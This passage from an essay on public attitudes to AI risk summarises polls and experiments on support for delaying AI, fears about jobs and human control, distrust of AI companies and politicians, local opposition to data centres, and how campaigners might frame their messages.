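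Support for a 50-year delay is more surprising, because many of the adults who took part would be dead before it ended. The delay would still make sense if AI brought only economic growth, since in Jones's model a 5% risk is then slightly too high to accept at all. If they expected AI to halve mortality, they would need some other reason to wait so long, such as concern for their grandchildren. They may also have found it easy to agree to a delay when nobody described the treatments they would miss.

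No published survey appears to have asked people for the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for large benefits. The Australian question tests a single level of risk, so the people who did not refuse might have a limit of 2% or 30%. It also refers to catastrophe, which many would survive, rather than extinction, and it combines two very different benefits. A better study would vary the risk and the benefit separately, and express the risk both as a percentage and as "1 in X" to see how much the wording affected answers.

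### Why people want caution

Fear of losing jobs is more widespread than fear of extinction. Seventy per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and 7% expected it to increase them. In the CBS poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects.

An experiment in 11 countries gives better evidence that jobs affect what people want from regulation. Researchers described different effects of AI in the workplace and asked how strictly governments should regulate it. According to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026), demand for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. It was highest when workers lost their jobs and firms made no extra profit. People therefore seem to object more when nobody gains than when companies get rich at workers' expense. However,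 the experiment took place in spring 2024 and did not test whether a risk of catastrophe would have had a larger effect.

Concern about human control is about as common as concern about jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers. One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned both the film *Terminator* and a future in which self-driving trucks replaced him. A poll that asks for one main worry would record only one of these two concerns for people like him.

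Many people also distrust AI companies. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe, and 73% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. People were more likely to want AI regulated if they saw it as a high risk or knew more about it. Left-wing and right-wing participants gave similar answers. Distrust may influence who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules at all.

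Americans don't have much confidence in their politicians to handle AI. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle it, and 30% approved of how Trump was handling it. That is a problem for supporters of a long pause, because a government would have to enforce the pause and decide when it was safe to end.

Some opposition to AI is about its local effects more than what it might eventually do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. If enough communities refused, AI might develop more slowly, but companies could build elsewhere, and the refusals would not make their models safer.

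Campaigners therefore have to decide which worries to address. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) discusses how to reframe messages about AI risk to mobilise the public, and cites civil rights, climate change and gun rights as issues that campaigns put on the political agenda. A campaign about jobs might win more supporters than one about extinction, but those supporters might want different policies. A pause would only postpone the loss of a truck driver's job if self-driving trucks arrived a few years later. In the King's College London research, more than half of the British public supported guaranteed retraining for displaced workers and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. These policies would help the driver but wouldn't make a superintelligence less likely to escape control.
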